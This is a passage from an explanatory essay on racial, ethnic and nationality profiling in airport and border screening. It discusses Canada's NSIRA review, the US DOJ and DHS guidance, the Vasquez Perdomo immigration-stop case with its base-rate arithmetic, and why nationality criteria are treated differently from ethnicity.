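In many of the scenarios, fewer than 5 per cent of the passengers who matched faced enforcement action or provided useful intelligence. Three of the 12 scenarios produced neither in the two years NSIRA examined. The border agency did not track the results of random examinations, so nobody could tell whether 5 per cent was good. That rate would be excellent if random examinations found a problem with one passenger in 1,000, but no better than random selection if they found a problem with one in 20.

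NSIRA found a risk that the programme was discriminatory, but said that a firm answer would require data on who was affected, which the agency did not collect. It recommended that a separate unit gather these data, so that the officers choosing passengers would not see them.

The government's response, which NSIRA also published, accepted all five recommendations. The border agency said it would review its policies and training and was developing its capacity to collect data. But it said it was satisfied that its targeting was justified, and conceded only that it could document the justification better. Nothing in the response shows that the rules did better than random checks, though missing paperwork doesn't prove that a rule had no basis.

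### Race in American screening

American courts treat airport checkpoint searches as administrative searches, which do not require suspicion of any individual. A passenger who objects to a racial profile would therefore rely mainly on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Under that guarantee, a government that openly classifies people by race must have a compelling reason and use race no more than necessary. A neutral rule that burdens one race more than others is constitutional unless officials intended that result. The Supreme Court has never decided whether an accurate racial profile at an airport checkpoint would be constitutional.

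The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidance for Federal Law Enforcement Agencies* (2023) told officers not to act on a belief that race, ethnicity, national origin or religion signals a higher risk of crime. They could consider such a trait only if trustworthy, specific information linked people who had it to a particular crime, organisation or threat. For example, a two-year-old report that most members of a Charleston drug ring shared an ethnicity would not justify focusing on that ethnicity in Los Angeles. The rule also covered decisions by AI tools.

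The guidance would have ruled out most ethnic profiles at airports, but the department exempted border checks, traveller vetting and protective inspections. Officers screening visitors to a federal courthouse had to follow it, but those screening air passengers did not. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance in January 2025, and the department's website now marks the guidance as archived.

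Airport officers instead come under a Homeland Security policy of April 2013. Tamara Kessler's memo *Nondiscriminatory Law Enforcement and Screening Activities* required the department's agencies, including TSA, to put the policy in any manual that covers race, ethnicity or nationality as a screening criterion. The policy barred the use of race and ethnicity in all but the most exceptional cases. It let agencies consider a connection to a particular country if an assessment of intelligence and risk supported doing so and the alternatives were inadequate. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, has criticised the department's rules for omitting religion, giving officers too much discretion and having no way to ensure compliance.

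In September 2025 the Supreme Court dealt with group statistics in a case about immigration stops in Los Angeles. According to the law firm Miller Mayer's summary, *Supreme Court Says Government Can Continue to Detain People in Los Angeles* (2025), agents were detaining people because of their apparent race or ethnicity, the language they spoke, where they were and the kind of work they seemed to do. A district judge had ordered the agents to stop relying on these factors. The Supreme Court suspended that order while the case continued and gave no reasons.

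An immigration officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and the US Supreme Court has held since 1975 that apparent ethnicity alone can't provide it (Penn State Dickinson Law fact sheet, 2025). In *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh accepted this in a concurring opinion that no other justice joined, but argued that ethnicity could count alongside other factors. He relied on a base rate, writing that about 10 per cent of people in the Los Angeles region, or some 2 million, were in the country illegally, and that many of them came from Mexico or Central America and spoke little English.

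The 10 per cent figure covers everyone in the region, so it doesn't show how much ethnicity adds. Suppose half of the region's 20 million people look Latino to an agent, including 1.6 million of the 2 million who are there illegally. The rate among people who look Latino would then be 16 per cent, and 84 of every 100 people whom agents stopped for looking Latino would have a right to be there. The rate might be a good deal higher for people in certain jobs and locations, but an agent would need to know how much higher. *Working While Brown is the New Driving While Black* (Dorf on Law, 2025) notes that reasonable suspicion is "considerably short" of more likely than not, so Kavanaugh did not need a high figure.

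Kavanaugh also appealed to common sense, a phrase that Stanford Law School's *Whose Common Sense?* examines. In the Prague case, by contrast, Lady Hale had said that many people would think it contrary to common sense to approach all passengers with an equally open mind, but that the law required it anyway.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by the other two liberal justices, dissented, arguing that the four factors, even together, described far too many people who had done nothing wrong. Kavanaugh had said that a person with a right to be in the country would be free to go after a brief encounter. Sotomayor answered that agents had been using force and handcuffs, and that citizens should not have to prove their status because of how they look or speak.

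The order has little bearing on airport security. It did not settle the case, and one justice's concurrence doesn't bind lower courts. In December 2025 Kavanaugh himself wrote, in a case about sending the National Guard to Illinois, that officers must not base immigration stops on race or ethnicity. The base rates in the two settings are also very different. A base rate of one in ten might contribute to a reasonable suspicion, but one in 10 million, like group A's in the airport example, could not, even if it were nine times everyone else's.

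### Why nationality is treated differently

States have to know people's nationality to apply immigration law, because citizens have a right to enter and foreigners usually need permission. The UN convention against racial discrimination therefore does not cover distinctions between citizens and non-citizens. Hale added that this does not let states discriminate among non-citizens on racial grounds. The American guidance of 2023 protected national origin (ancestry or the characteristics people associate with a country) but not nationality (citizenship). The Washington Times (2023) reported that 50 progressive groups had asked the government to prevent officers from using nationality as a proxy for race or religion.

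Nationality is also easier to establish than ethnicity, because an officer can read it in a passport but has to guess at ethnicity from someone's face, name or clothes. A rule about Nigerian passports does not apply to a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Nigeria, whereas the officers at Eindhoven stopped a Dutch citizen. A passport rule is therefore less likely to make a country's own minorities feel like second-class citizens, which was one of the Dutch judges' main concerns.

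These reasons justify using nationality to decide who needs a visa, but they are weaker when officers use it to predict who is carrying drugs or a bomb. "People from this country smuggle more often" is the same kind of generalisation as "people of this ethnicity smuggle more often", and it is just as unfair to the innocent majority. Canadian law protects "national or ethnic origin", and NSIRA treated indicators closely related to national origin as needing the same justification as the others. British law in the Prague case also counted nationality as a racial ground, though ministers could authorise exceptions.

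The EU's 2022 judgment might limit nationality rules indirectly. A rule that selects Nigerian passport holders would select almost only Black passengers, so it could put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage even though nationality is not on the directive's list. The judges did not discuss such a rule. If they applied the test strictly, most nationality criteria could fail it, because few countries have the same ethnic mix as the passengers on an average flight.
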